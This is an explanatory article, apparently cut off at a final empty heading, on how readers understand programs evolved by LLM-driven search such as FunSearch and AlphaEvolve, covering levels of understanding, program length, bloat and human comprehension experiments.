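# How well people understand synthesized programs as the programs grow longer

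## Synthesized programs and what it means to understand one

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs. *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), defines it as the task of finding a program in a given programming language that satisfies the user's intent, expressed as a specification. The specification may be a logical formula, a few examples of inputs with the right outputs, or a procedure that scores candidate programs. Researchers have worked on program synthesis since AI research began in the 1950s. The older methods covered in the survey enumerate candidate programs, pass the specification to a constraint solver, or search at random. More recent systems use a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, to write the candidates.

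A synthesized program is source code that an automated search or a language model generates, with no person writing it line by line. It looks like any other code, but it has no author who can explain why each line is there, so a reader has to work out the reasons from the code or do without them.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) share one basic loop. A person supplies a starting program, which may be trivial, and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score. The system draws a few earlier programs from a database, favouring those with high scores (and, in FunSearch, shorter ones), and puts them into a prompt. A language model then generates a new program or an edit to an old one. The evaluator runs the result, and if it scores well, the system adds it to the database, so it can appear in later prompts. In *Mathematical discoveries from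 program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) drew about a million samples from their language model this way. The result is an evolved program, descended from many earlier programs that scored well.

A person can write a fixed part of the program, called the skeleton, and let the search change only the rest. FunSearch usually evolved only a priority function, which scores each available choice, and the skeleton took the choice with the highest score.

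Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10–20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves an entire code file of up to hundreds of lines. These figures are approximate, since one priority function that FunSearch found for the cap set problem, which concerns large sets of points with no three in a line, has 33 lines as printed, and AlphaEvolve has produced some very short programs. Still, the upper limit rose at least tenfold in about a year and a half. The extra room was useful, because results got worse when Novikov and colleagues let AlphaEvolve change only one component of a program for finding faster matrix multiplication instead of the full file.

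### Why code looked like the transparent option

A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. The original claims about synthesized programs were more limited than the impression that code avoids this problem, and they were based on different comparisons.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argued that a decision procedure in ordinary code is easier to deploy than a neural network, which typically needs special hardware and is notoriously hard to verify against its design specification. They also wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", but they meant that the programs are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, not than a neural network. One of the mathematical objects in the paper consists of more than 200,000 vectors and is generated by a program of a few lines, and almost any program that short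 is clear compared with such a list.

Some evidence supported the claim. The team noticed a symmetry while reading one of the programs, narrowed the next search to symmetric objects, and got a better result. In *FunSearch*, the company's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the paper, as saying of the system's solutions, "When I study them, I learn something". So experts can learn from short evolved programs. However, these experts had helped to build or apply the system, so their experience is a weak guide to what an outsider would learn from the same code.

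AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic for Borg, the Google cluster manager that assigns computing jobs to machines. A heuristic is a rule that gives good but not guaranteed-best decisions. Novikov and colleagues preferred this one to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and reward. They report that the code performed better and had clear advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google DeepMind's announcement for a general audience, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presents the same four as advantages of human-readable code.

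The rule is seven lines long. It computes the fractions of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use, and combines them into one score. A poor score wastes capacity but doesn't break anything, because Borg has already established that every machine on the list can run the job. It is easy to believe that such a rule has the four advantages, but this is no evidence about whether a file of several hundred lines has them too.

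In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, contrary to common opinion. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Programs consist largely of rules and branches, so the same argument applies to them. Their notation may help a reader, but a large enough program will still be hard to understand.

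### Four levels of understanding

Understanding a program means being able to do something with it. This can involve several abilities, four of which are distinct even for a tiny program. Suppose a search has produced the following priority function for a shared office printer. The function scores each waiting document by the minutes it has waited and its number of pages, and the printer takes the document with the highest score.

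```python
def priority(wait, pages):
    score = wait / pages
    return score if pages < 10 else score - 2
```

A program is *readable* if a person can parse each line and state its immediate effect. A beginner in Python can do this for the program here. The second line divides minutes by pages, and the third returns the quotient if the document has fewer than ten pages and the quotient minus 2 otherwise.

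A program is *simulatable* if a person can work out its output for a given input by hand in reasonable time. For example, a three-page document that has waited 6 minutes scores 2, and a twenty-page document that has waited 50 minutes scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the three-page document goes first.

A program is *predictable* if a person can say how it will behave on new kinds of input without running it. This requires statements about whole classes of cases. For example, if one-page documents keep arriving and none waits longer than a minute, their scores never exceed 1. A twenty-page document is then guaranteed a turn once wait/20 − 2 is greater than 1, which happens after an hour. A careful reader can also foresee that staff will split a twenty-page document into three parts to avoid the deduction, and that an empty document of zero pages will crash the program.

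Finally, a program is *explained* if a person can say why it works and when it would stop working. Much of the printer rule has a good explanation. Each document delays everything behind it, and a short one delays the rest least, so dividing by pages keeps the average wait down. Because the waiting time is in the numerator, a long document's score keeps rising, so the document does not wait forever, provided that the printer keeps up with the other work. The rule also relies on page count as an estimate of printing time, so it would go wrong in an office that printed two-page posters at five minutes a page.

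The last line is harder to understand because it is unclear why the threshold is ten pages and the deduction is 2. If every document in the queue has ten pages or more, the deduction applies to all of them equally and doesn't affect the order. In a mixed queue it does, and the two numbers may then reflect a real feature of this office or just an accident of the records on which the evaluator scored the candidates. A reader can't tell which from the code, whereas a human author would probably remember why they chose those numbers.

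The levels get harder in roughly this order, but reaching a harder level doesn't always require reaching the easier ones. Someone may grasp the principle (short documents first, with credit for waiting) without ever calculating a score, or do every calculation correctly and still miss the principle.

### How the levels relate to earlier definitions

Lipton's term *simulatability* is close to the second level. In his account, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He adds that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the total size of the model and one that depends on the computation for a single output. In a decision tree, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. Similarly, a program with many branches may have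 300 lines but use only 15 of them on any one input. Loops can make even a short program require a lot of computation. Many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results came from search programs, which look for the wanted object by trial and improvement. Novikov and colleagues gave such a program a fixed time to run, for example 1,000 seconds, and nobody can do that much computation by hand, however short the code. The number of lines can therefore overstate or understate how hard a program is to simulate.

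Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. In practice, researchers often make models simulatable by keeping them small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's term, limits the depth of decision trees and looks for short expressions in symbolic regression (an automated search for a formula that fits data).

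The third level corresponds to the definition of interpretability in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which counts a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. An experimenter can therefore measure both accuracy and time, though a method that does better on one may do worse on the other. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper reproduce its pages on a pilot study in which four participants assigned photographs of animals to groups. When they saw both typical and untypical examples of each group, they were right 87.5% of the time and took 1.37 minutes per question. When they saw only typical examples, they were right 75% of the time and took 1.04 minutes. A study of four people sorting photographs is weak evidence about code, but it illustrates how to test prediction.

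The definition leaves open whether the user may run the method before answering. This matters for programs because they are usually easy to run. Someone who runs the printer function on every case can predict its output perfectly without understanding any of it. This is why the user must predict the output without running the program.

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) restates the idea of prediction more formally. Write *f* for the model, *h* for the user's mental model of it, and *τ* for the translation of inputs and outputs into terms that the user thinks in. The user can predict the model if

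*h*(*τ*(*x*)) = *τ*(*f*(*x*)),

so that translating the input and then predicting gives the same answer as running the model and then translating its output. It follows that predictability depends on how coarse the translation is. An office worker who thinks only in terms of "short" and "long" documents, and of "soon" and "later", may predict the printer quite well with a mental model that contains no division and no threshold. The same worker could not say which of two nine-page documents comes first.

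Papers in this literature use terms differently. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, which applies the second level's name to the third level. A high score for "simulatability" may therefore mean either of two abilities, and the reader has to check which task the participants performed.

### Local and global understanding

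All four levels can apply to a part of a program or to the whole. Local understanding means knowing what one part does, and global understanding means knowing how all the parts together produce the behaviour. (Writers on machine learning often use "local" differently, for understanding a model's output on one input.) In the printer example, the three-line function is one part. How long people wait also depends on the loop that calls the function, the speed of the machine and the pattern of arrivals, so a reader can know the function thoroughly and still be wrong about the waiting times.

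Lipton's second notion, *decomposability*, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. In the printer function, the inputs and the division have one, but the constants 10 and 2 do not. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats simulatability as understanding the whole model at once and decomposability as understanding it module by module. Its example of a mostly decomposable model is the generalized additive model. Because this model adds up separate contributions from each input, with no interaction effects, a reader who knows every part is close to knowing the whole.

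The lines of a program usually affect one another. One line changes a variable, a second tests it, and a third behaves differently as a result. Twenty lines form 190 pairs, 300 lines form 44,850, and 5,000 lines form about 12.5 million. Most pairs in a real program have no direct connection, and a good division into functions lets a reader ignore many more, so these counts are upper limits and a poor measure of the work of reading. But because possible connections multiply much faster than lines, a person can understand one function after another and still fall behind on the whole program.

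How much this matters depends on what the program is for. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, separates cases in which a machine-learning method only proposes candidates, which someone can then verify by other means, from cases in which no such check is practical. In the first kind, reliability rests on the independent check. A large cap set is an example, because a computer can confirm that no three of its points lie in a line even if nobody understands the program that built it. A scheduling rule has to work on jobs that nobody has submitted yet, so an engineer has more reason to want to predict and explain the behavior of the whole rule. That is possible when the rule has seven lines. It is an open question which of the four levels a reader can still reach, for the parts and for the whole, when a program has 20, 300 or 5,000 lines.

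## How the search method sets the length of a program

Evolved programs differ in length partly because some problems need more code and partly because people set up the searches differently. The set-up determines which code the search can change, what program it starts from, how the language model delivers its changes, and whether short programs have an advantage. Anyone who has to understand an evolved program should learn how the search was set up before reading the code. A twelve-line priority function does nothing without the skeleton that calls it, though it may look complete. In a 400-line file, 350 lines may predate the search, and their author may still be able to explain them.

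### Why FunSearch programs are short

The skeleton is probably the main reason for the programs' length. In the cap set search, the skeleton lists all the vectors, calls the priority function on each, sorts the vectors by score and adds them to the set one at a time, skipping any that would put three points in a line. The search can change only the priority function, which initially returns 0 for every vector.

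Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose this arrangement because it gave better results, not to make the code easier to read. A language model that also has to reproduce the sorting and checking has more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole program. The team tested the skeleton on admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large cap sets. Two of five runs with the skeleton found the full-size set. None of five did without it, when the evolved program had to output the complete ordered list of vectors itself.

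Moving code into the skeleton shortens the evolved part but not the whole program. The priority function ranks the vectors, but whether a vector ends up in the cap set also depends on which vectors the skeleton has already added.

The prompt probably limits length as well. FunSearch gives the language model two earlier versions of the function and the header of a new one, and the model writes the body. Because it writes one function at a time and is given two short examples, it is likely to produce a function of similar length. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples gave better results than one, with diminishing returns beyond that, but they did not report the effect on length. In slides for a keynote talk, Romera Paredes (2024) described the target as concise code, "say, < 100 lines of code".

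### How strongly FunSearch prefers shorter programs

FunSearch's preference for shorter programs takes effect when it picks the examples for a prompt. It keeps its programs in ten separate populations, called islands, and groups the programs on each island into clusters. All programs in a cluster have exactly the same score on every test input. FunSearch first picks a cluster, favouring high scores, and then picks a program within it, favouring short ones. If *L* is the length of a program in characters, the probability of picking program *i* from its cluster is

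*p*ᵢ = exp(−(*L*ᵢ − *L*min) / *L*max) / Σⱼ exp(−(*L*ⱼ − *L*min) / *L*max),

where *L*min and *L*max are the lengths of the shortest and longest programs in the cluster. This is the rule in DeepMind's *program_database.py* (2023), in a version that a later project, CodePDE, adapted for its own use. The formula printed in the FunSearch paper is slightly different. It uses negative lengths, which make its denominator negative, so taken literally it would favour longer programs. The surrounding text says the opposite, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.

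For a cluster of three programs, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Length in characters | (*L* − *L*min) / *L*max | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 600 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

If the longest program in a cluster is three times the length of the shortest, the shortest is about twice as likely to enter the prompt. Because the fraction in the exponent is always below 1, the shortest program is never more than *e* (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the longest, however long the longest is. The prompt is also more likely to get a long program when the cluster holds many of them. If a cluster holds one program of 300 characters and nine of 900, the short one has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 10% if length did not matter.

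Scores affect selection far more than length does. The probability of picking a cluster is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is its score and *T* is a setting that starts at 0.1. At that starting value, if the score is the size of a cap set, one extra vector makes a cluster e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. A longer program that scores better goes into a different cluster, so it isn't penalized for being longer than lower-scoring programs, and the preference for short code is only a tie-breaker. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested several components of FunSearch by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the length preference, so its actual effect on the programs is unknown.

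FunSearch favours shorter programs mainly for reasons other than readability. Romera-Paredes and colleagues loosely connect this preference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and believe it helps FunSearch handle large problems. Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, adapted FunSearch to look for sets of bit sequences that remain distinguishable after some bits are deleted. They kept the preference, assuming that shorter functions often take less computation to run, though they note that this is not always true. They also prompt the model to keep the code short and to comment it so that it is easy to understand. These two requests can conflict, because FunSearch measures length in characters, and comments and descriptive names make a program longer.

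Weindel and Heckel added a step that discards a new function if it assigns the same priorities as one already in its cluster. This stops the database from filling up with longer versions of the same rule. But it keeps whichever version came first, so it can also throw away a shorter one.

In one case, Romera-Paredes and colleagues on the FunSearch team got a clearer program by letting it grow. To understand how a twelve-line priority function produced a full-size admissible set, they continued the search with a small penalty for every vector that the function ranked highly but the skeleton had to reject. They expected a function that described the set more tightly and relied less on the skeleton to be easier to interpret. The new function had 23 lines and produced a set of the same size, and they found that it revealed the regularities more clearly.

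### What lets AlphaEvolve programs grow

In AlphaEvolve, a user puts special comments around one or more blocks of code, and the search can change anything inside those blocks. The blocks can be anywhere in the file and can contain several functions. The code outside them is the skeleton. This removes FunSearch's limit of one function, although a user can still mark only a small block.

The language model usually supplies its changes as pairs of text segments. The first segment must match part of the current program exactly, and AlphaEvolve replaces it with the second. One answer may contain several pairs. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model replaces three layers of an image classifier with six and changes its training method in a separate edit.

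With this format, how much the model has to write depends on the size of the change, not the size of the program. To alter three lines of a 300-line file, the model doesn't have to write out the other 297, so it can't introduce errors by miscopying them. Old code stays unless an edit removes it, so a line in the final program may have survived because it was useful or because no successful edit touched it. For very short code, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, the user can tell the model to output the whole block.

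Long prompts make larger programs practical. FunSearch's prompts contain only earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve's prompts can contain several earlier programs with their scores and outputs, and the user can add instructions, equations, code or research papers. They also include a reminder to keep edits consistent. For example, if one edit refers to a new setting, another has to define it.

In the search for faster matrix multiplication, several functions evolved together. Novikov and colleagues print the changes made to one program from that search over 15 successive rounds of editing. The changes affect the training method, the starting values, the function that measures error and the list of settings to try. They add a net 150 lines. The last changed passage is near line 120 in the original file and near line 270 in the evolved one, so the file up to that point more than doubled in length.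 Many of the new settings appear both in the list and in the code that uses them, and a search limited to one function could not have made both changes.

The user's choice of what to evolve also affects program length. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructor programs, which build the desired object directly, work better for highly symmetric objects because such programs tend to be more concise. They suspect that search programs work better for objects without symmetry.

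AlphaEvolve users can choose to ask for simple code. Novikov and colleagues mention simplicity as a quality that is hard to capture in an ordinary evaluator. A separate call to a language model can grade it, and AlphaEvolve can then add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail. They describe no default preference for short code. The database is meant to balance good scores against variety, and its description includes nothing like FunSearch's tie-breaker. Two AlphaEvolve programs of the same length may therefore come from searches with quite different incentives, so a reader needs to know whether simplicity was one of the scores.

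### Bloat in older genetic programming

Programs might grow indefinitely if the search method doesn't favor short code. In genetic programming, an older field that evolved programs by changing them at random and exchanging pieces between them, programs often became longer during a run without a matching gain in score. Researchers call this bloat.

William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997) that selecting programs for good scores makes them grow longer. Once a search has found good programs, improvements become rare, and most of the new programs that survive only equal their parents' score. There are many more long ways than short ways to write a program with a given behaviour. For example, `x` can also be written as `x + 0`, `x * 1` or `(x + 0) * 1`. A random change that leaves the score intact is therefore more likely to lengthen the program than to shorten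 it, so the average length rises even though the search does not reward length.

FunSearch's tie-breaker acts at this point because it compares only programs with equal scores. A language model also changes code less randomly than the older methods. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that models trained on human code tend to write code with similar traits, a bias that traditional genetic programming lacks. Such a model is unlikely to write `(x + 0) * 1`. But it may well add another special case or a final clean-up phase that looks sensible and contributes nothing, which a reader will find much harder to dismiss than an added zero.

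### How much programs grow in practice

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of complete records from 121 evolutionary search runs, covering 10,672 programs. The runs used five language models and four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), with 100 search iterations per run. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten C++ problems from AtCoder programming contests in which entrants compete for the best score.

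The programs grew only modestly during the search. In the mathematics runs, the best program at the end had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the seed, the program from which the run started. In the contest runs, which started from much larger seeds, the ratio stayed close to 1.0, so a program that was long at the end was typically about as long at the start.

Numerical constants increased faster than lines in the mathematics runs, to a median of 1.70 times the seed's number. At these rates, a seed of 100 lines with 20 constants would become a program of 133 lines with 34 constants. The code may therefore become denser, with more computation and interaction in each line, even when its length hardly changes. Constants are often the hardest part of a program to explain, as with the 10 and 2 in the printer rule. In the contest runs, the number of constants stayed near its starting value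 too.

The earlier *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein et al., 2025) found that language models tended to write more complex code when prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes made the resulting algorithms perform worse. This is compatible with the finding above, because a program can become more complex without becoming much longer.

The EvoTrace ratios are medians for fairly short searches, and individual cases vary a lot. One edit in the dataset replaced three lines, including a placeholder comment, with 127 lines that brought in two new libraries. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program also grew by much more than a third. The seed is a good guide to the final length only if it is already a working program of some size, rather than nearly empty.

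### What the edits do

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit the searches made into one or more of nine types. The most common was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers but leaves the structure and length alone. This helps to explain why programs grew so little. Composition makes a program longer by adding a component and keeping the existing ones, while pruning removes part of the program.

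The most common edits were not the most useful. Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.58 times the odds of improving the score, those that made the code more efficient had 1.61 times, and those that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times. The first figure is the least certain because it rests on only 104 edits and the labels for this type were less reliable. When one of the researchers labelled 200 edits independently, their labels agreed well with the model's overall but poorly for this type.

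Pruning sometimes helped, which means that a search can keep harmful code for a while. In one run, the score rose after an edit deleted the final phase of an optimization program and adjusted several constants. The new constants may account for some of the improvement.

In the median run, about 30% of the added lines repeated lines that an ancestor of the same program had lost, usually about five iterations earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues call these lines byte-identical, but according to their appendix the figure also includes lines that came back with different numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. In one of them, a setting called `cooling_rate` changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988, returned to 0.99992 a few iterations later, and then disappeared and returned again. Edits like these use up the search budget without adding much length. They also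 suggest that there is no deep reason for the last digit of such a number.

Editing a program by replacing parts of it may also encourage a model to make small numerical adjustments. The evidence comes from a single contest problem, on which 20% of the code lines that deepseek-reasoner changed this way were earlier lines with new numbers. The share fell to 2% when the model had to write out the whole program each time.

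### Starting from the seed

Much of a program's length comes from the seed and the task, so the seed is the first thing to ask for. If a person wrote the seed, its names and structure reflect that person's intentions, and it may have documentation. If another model wrote it, the reader can at least tell which parts of the program came from the seed and which the search added.

The path from the seed to the final program is often short. In EvoTrace, the best program at the end of a run was a median of six edits from the seed in mathematics and four in the contest problems. Most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were on branches that did not lead to the best one. If the system has kept its records, a reader can go through a handful of edits in order, with the score before and after each, instead of reading the finished file all at once. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program needed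 15 rounds, which is still few enough to follow.

Some details along this path may not have been necessary. Pelleriti and colleagues chose 36 points at which a run had found a new best program, and at each one they gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but in the median case its new programs reached 76% of the original score. The exact text of a program was therefore partly a matter of luck, although the prompt reliably produced programs of a certain quality.

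The constants also need to be interpreted with caution. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs, left their structure unchanged and tuned a few of their constants with a standard optimization method, using 24 trials for each program. This improved 22 of them. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the tuned program with the best program of the whole run, the tuned program was at least as good. Much of the late progress in the mathematics runs may therefore have come from finding better constants for an existing structure. It can help to read the structure first and treat the constants as settings, checking how much the score changes when each one is varied.

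Some of the code a search adds may help only on the tests used during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 contest runs on private test cases that the search had not used. Nine runs had improved on both the public and the private cases, nine had improved on the public cases but got worse on the private ones, and the other twelve showed no change on the private cases. A line that raised the public score was therefore not necessarily a good idea, and readers can't tell whether it was from the search record alone.

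The records also don't show how much of a final program is needed. Pelleriti and colleagues built a tool that can remove components from a program and rerun it, but they report no results from doing so. Someone who wants to know which lines matter in a particular program has to remove code from the final version and test it again.

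## How to test whether a reader has understood a program

*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) describes such an experiment as a kind of challenge. The experimenter provides some code, and a participant who claims to understand it has to prove it by performing a task. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so the task in effect defines it. Two reports may therefore both claim that engineers "understood" a program, even though one group only repeated what each line does and the other repaired a fault.

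### A task for each level

The four levels of understanding call for different tasks:

| Level | Task | With the printer function |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Paraphrase a line | Say what the last line does |
| Simulatable | Compute an output by hand | Find the score of a twelve-page document that has waited 30 minutes |
| Predictable | Predict behaviour on new kinds of input, without running the program | Say what happens to long documents on a day when one-page documents arrive every few seconds |
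| Explained | Repair or adapt the program | Change the rule for an office that prints posters |

Paraphrasing a program shows that the reader knows the programming language. But a reader can paraphrase every line correctly and still not know what the printer the program controls will do over a day.

Asking readers to compute a program's output is a limited test of understanding. Feitelson classes this task as interpretation, because readers can follow the code one instruction at a time, as a computer would, without grasping what it is for. The task is harder if the experimenter takes the code away before asking the question. Readers then have to answer from their idea of what the program does, which Feitelson counts as comprehension proper.

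Prediction on unseen inputs is better evidence, but its value depends on the inputs. If they resemble cases the reader has already seen, the reader may be extrapolating from those cases and ignoring the program. Testing a second group that sees the cases but not the program will reveal this. Readers can also score well by guessing. On ten yes-or-no questions, a person who guesses every time gets at least eight right about once in 18 attempts. Alternatively, the reader can choose the inputs, for example by writing tests for the program's special cases or stating when not to use it. Feitelson lists both among the tasks that require comprehension.

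Repair and adaptation tasks are closest to what engineers do, but they offer the most ways to succeed without understanding the program. A person can find a missing value that crashes the program, or move a few lines into a separate function, without knowing what the program does. The kind of fault also matters, because an error of commission is visible in the code, while a reader can notice an omission only by having some idea of what the code should do. Many programmers read only as much as the task requires, so a successful repair is evidence only about the part they repaired. An evolved program also comes with an evaluator that scores any change, so a reader who can run the evaluator freely can find a good repair by trial and error, much as the search did.

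### Why a feeling of understanding is weak evidence

Asking readers whether they understood a program takes much less work than testing them, and researchers often do it. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code. Thirty of the studies asked participants for their opinion, and nine of those measured nothing else.

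Readers' opinions of whether they understood a program can differ from their test results. Feitelson cites work by Scalabrino and colleagues, who recorded both whether people thought they had understood a piece of code and whether they could answer questions about it. They used the difference to measure how deceptive the code was.

Familiarity is a likely source of false confidence. In an experiment by Ajami and colleagues, also described by Feitelson, people took slightly longer over loops that count down than over ordinary loops. They made more mistakes on loops that began or ended at an unusual value. Feitelson's colleagues suggested that time reflects how difficult code is, while errors reflect how far it departs from what the reader expects. Readers who recognise a standard loop may stop checking its details. This is a particular risk with evolved programs, because a language model trained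 on human code writes familiar-looking lines, and later edits may change a single number in them. The reader then mistakes the line for its usual version and believes they have understood it.

### Learned rules that improved people's performance

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people those rules in a way that measurably improves their performance. A system that evolves programs meets the ultra-strong criterion only if people get better at a task by studying the code it prints.

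Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) were the first to meet the standard in an experiment. They used inductive logic programming, which learns short logic programs from examples, and defined comprehensibility by how accurately people classified new cases after briefly studying a learned program. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, participants could not reliably work out a concept about relations between things from the examples alone, but they could apply the learned definition to new cases once they were given it.

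The result shows that people can learn from a synthesized program, at least when the task is a simple classification. Some of the same researchers then looked for cases in which a learned program makes people worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write the effect as a difference:

*E* = *C*(with explanation) − *C*(without).

Two groups study the same examples, and only one also receives an explanation made from the learned program. Both groups then answer new questions. The program is beneficial if the group with the explanation has higher average accuracy than the other group, and harmful if it has lower accuracy.

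One experiment used noughts and crosses, disguised as the "Island Game" because most people already know how to play the original well. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource, which correspond to the lines of the original game. Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions, of which five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then went through nine training questions, after which everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures. Finally, everyone answered 15 more questions and described the strategy behind six of their moves.

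People given an explanation from a short program that was easy to carry out did significantly better than those who learned alone. When the program was too complex or too laborious to apply, people did significantly worse than those with no explanation, so reading even a correct program can impair a reader's performance.

Participants read sentences and looked at pictures derived from the rules, so the experiment tested whether they could use the rules, not whether they could read a program. The final questions were rotated and flipped versions of the first 15, so they only weakly tested whether participants could make predictions for new kinds of input.

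Ai and colleagues graded the written answers on a scale from 0 to 4 that would be useful for testing other readers. An answer scores 1 if it correctly mentions one element of the rule, as in "This move gives me a pair." It scores 3 if it mentions every element in the right order, without ambiguity. To score 4, it has to connect the elements causally, for example by saying that the opponent can block only one of two pairs. A score of 4 comes close to the fourth level of understanding, and the lower scores show how much of a rule a person can recite without reaching that level.

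### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that a learned program can help only within two limits, one on learning the program and the other on using it. They called the range between these limits a cognitive window.

The limit on learning treats a person as searching through possible programs. Suppose that there are *m* templates for a rule, each with at most *j* conditions, and *p* names to fill them with. Writing one rule means choosing a template and filling 1 + *j* places. If everyone in a group can take in at most *n* rules, the largest space of programs that the group can cope with is

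*B* = *mⁿ* · *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*).

With four templates, two conditions and five names, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 ways to write one rule, 250,000 ways to write two, and 62.5 billion ways to write four. A program from a space larger than *B* is expected to harm the reader. The formula explains why a few extra rules could matter so much, but it can't give a maximum length until someone has found *n* for the people in question. An earlier system for chess endgames allowed between five and nine rules in each definition, based on a supposed limit of human short-term memory.

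Ai and colleagues estimate the work of using a program by adding up the symbols in everything a person must evaluate. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each square. Finding one legal move counts as 34. A program offers no benefit if applying it takes at least as much work as solving the problem with a program that uses only the rules of the game.

Two programs for noughts and crosses illustrate this. The one learned by the system MIGO is written only in terms of legal moves and wins. To win in two moves, the player must find a move after which the opponent cannot win at once and has no reply that stops the player from winning on the next turn, which means imagining every reply. A second system, MIPlain, could also count pairs, which are lines with two marks of one player and an empty third square. Its rule is to make a move that leaves the player with two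 pairs and the opponent with none.

MIPlain's program has eight rules as printed, two more than MIGO's. Yet Ai and colleagues calculate that the longer program takes less mental effort to use for wins in two or three moves, and the same effort for wins in one. The idea of a pair saves the reader some searching. A helper function that replaces a calculation with a familiar idea might help a reader of an evolved program in the same way, even though it adds lines.

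Ai and colleagues call both limits conjectures. Their experiments support the general pattern but don't establish the exact formulas, and the programs they tested are far shorter than even a typical FunSearch function.

The order in which people see the rules also matters. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Muggleton and Schmid, 2022) found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. This may be a reason to read an evolved program from its seed onward, although the study's participants did not read code.

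### How many operations a person can follow

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested two of the four levels separately on a much larger group of 1,000 people, recruited online and all with at least a high-school education. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results) and a very small neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes.

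Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no answer for a given input. For the regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. They then said what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier figures but had no blank worksheet for a second calculation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would get either question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

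| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

When people carried out the network's calculations, their results were clearly better than guessing (60%), but their predictions of how the network would respond to a small change were not distinguishable from guessing (54%). This supports treating simulation and prediction as separate abilities.

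Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed on each input, including comparisons and reads from memory. In one of their trees, an input that stopped five levels down took 17 operations, and one that stopped ten levels down took 32. As the count rose, people took longer with every type of model, and some needed more than half an hour for a network. Only decision trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the count rose. The other two models covered narrower ranges of operation counts, and some participants may not have understood what the worksheets required.

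People were consistently unable to interpret the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that readers may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the networks were that large, so we can't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model was responsible. If the figure is roughly right, though, very short programs can exceed it. A two-line loop that performs two operations on each of 50 items already reaches 100.

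### Longer rules, new concepts and repetition

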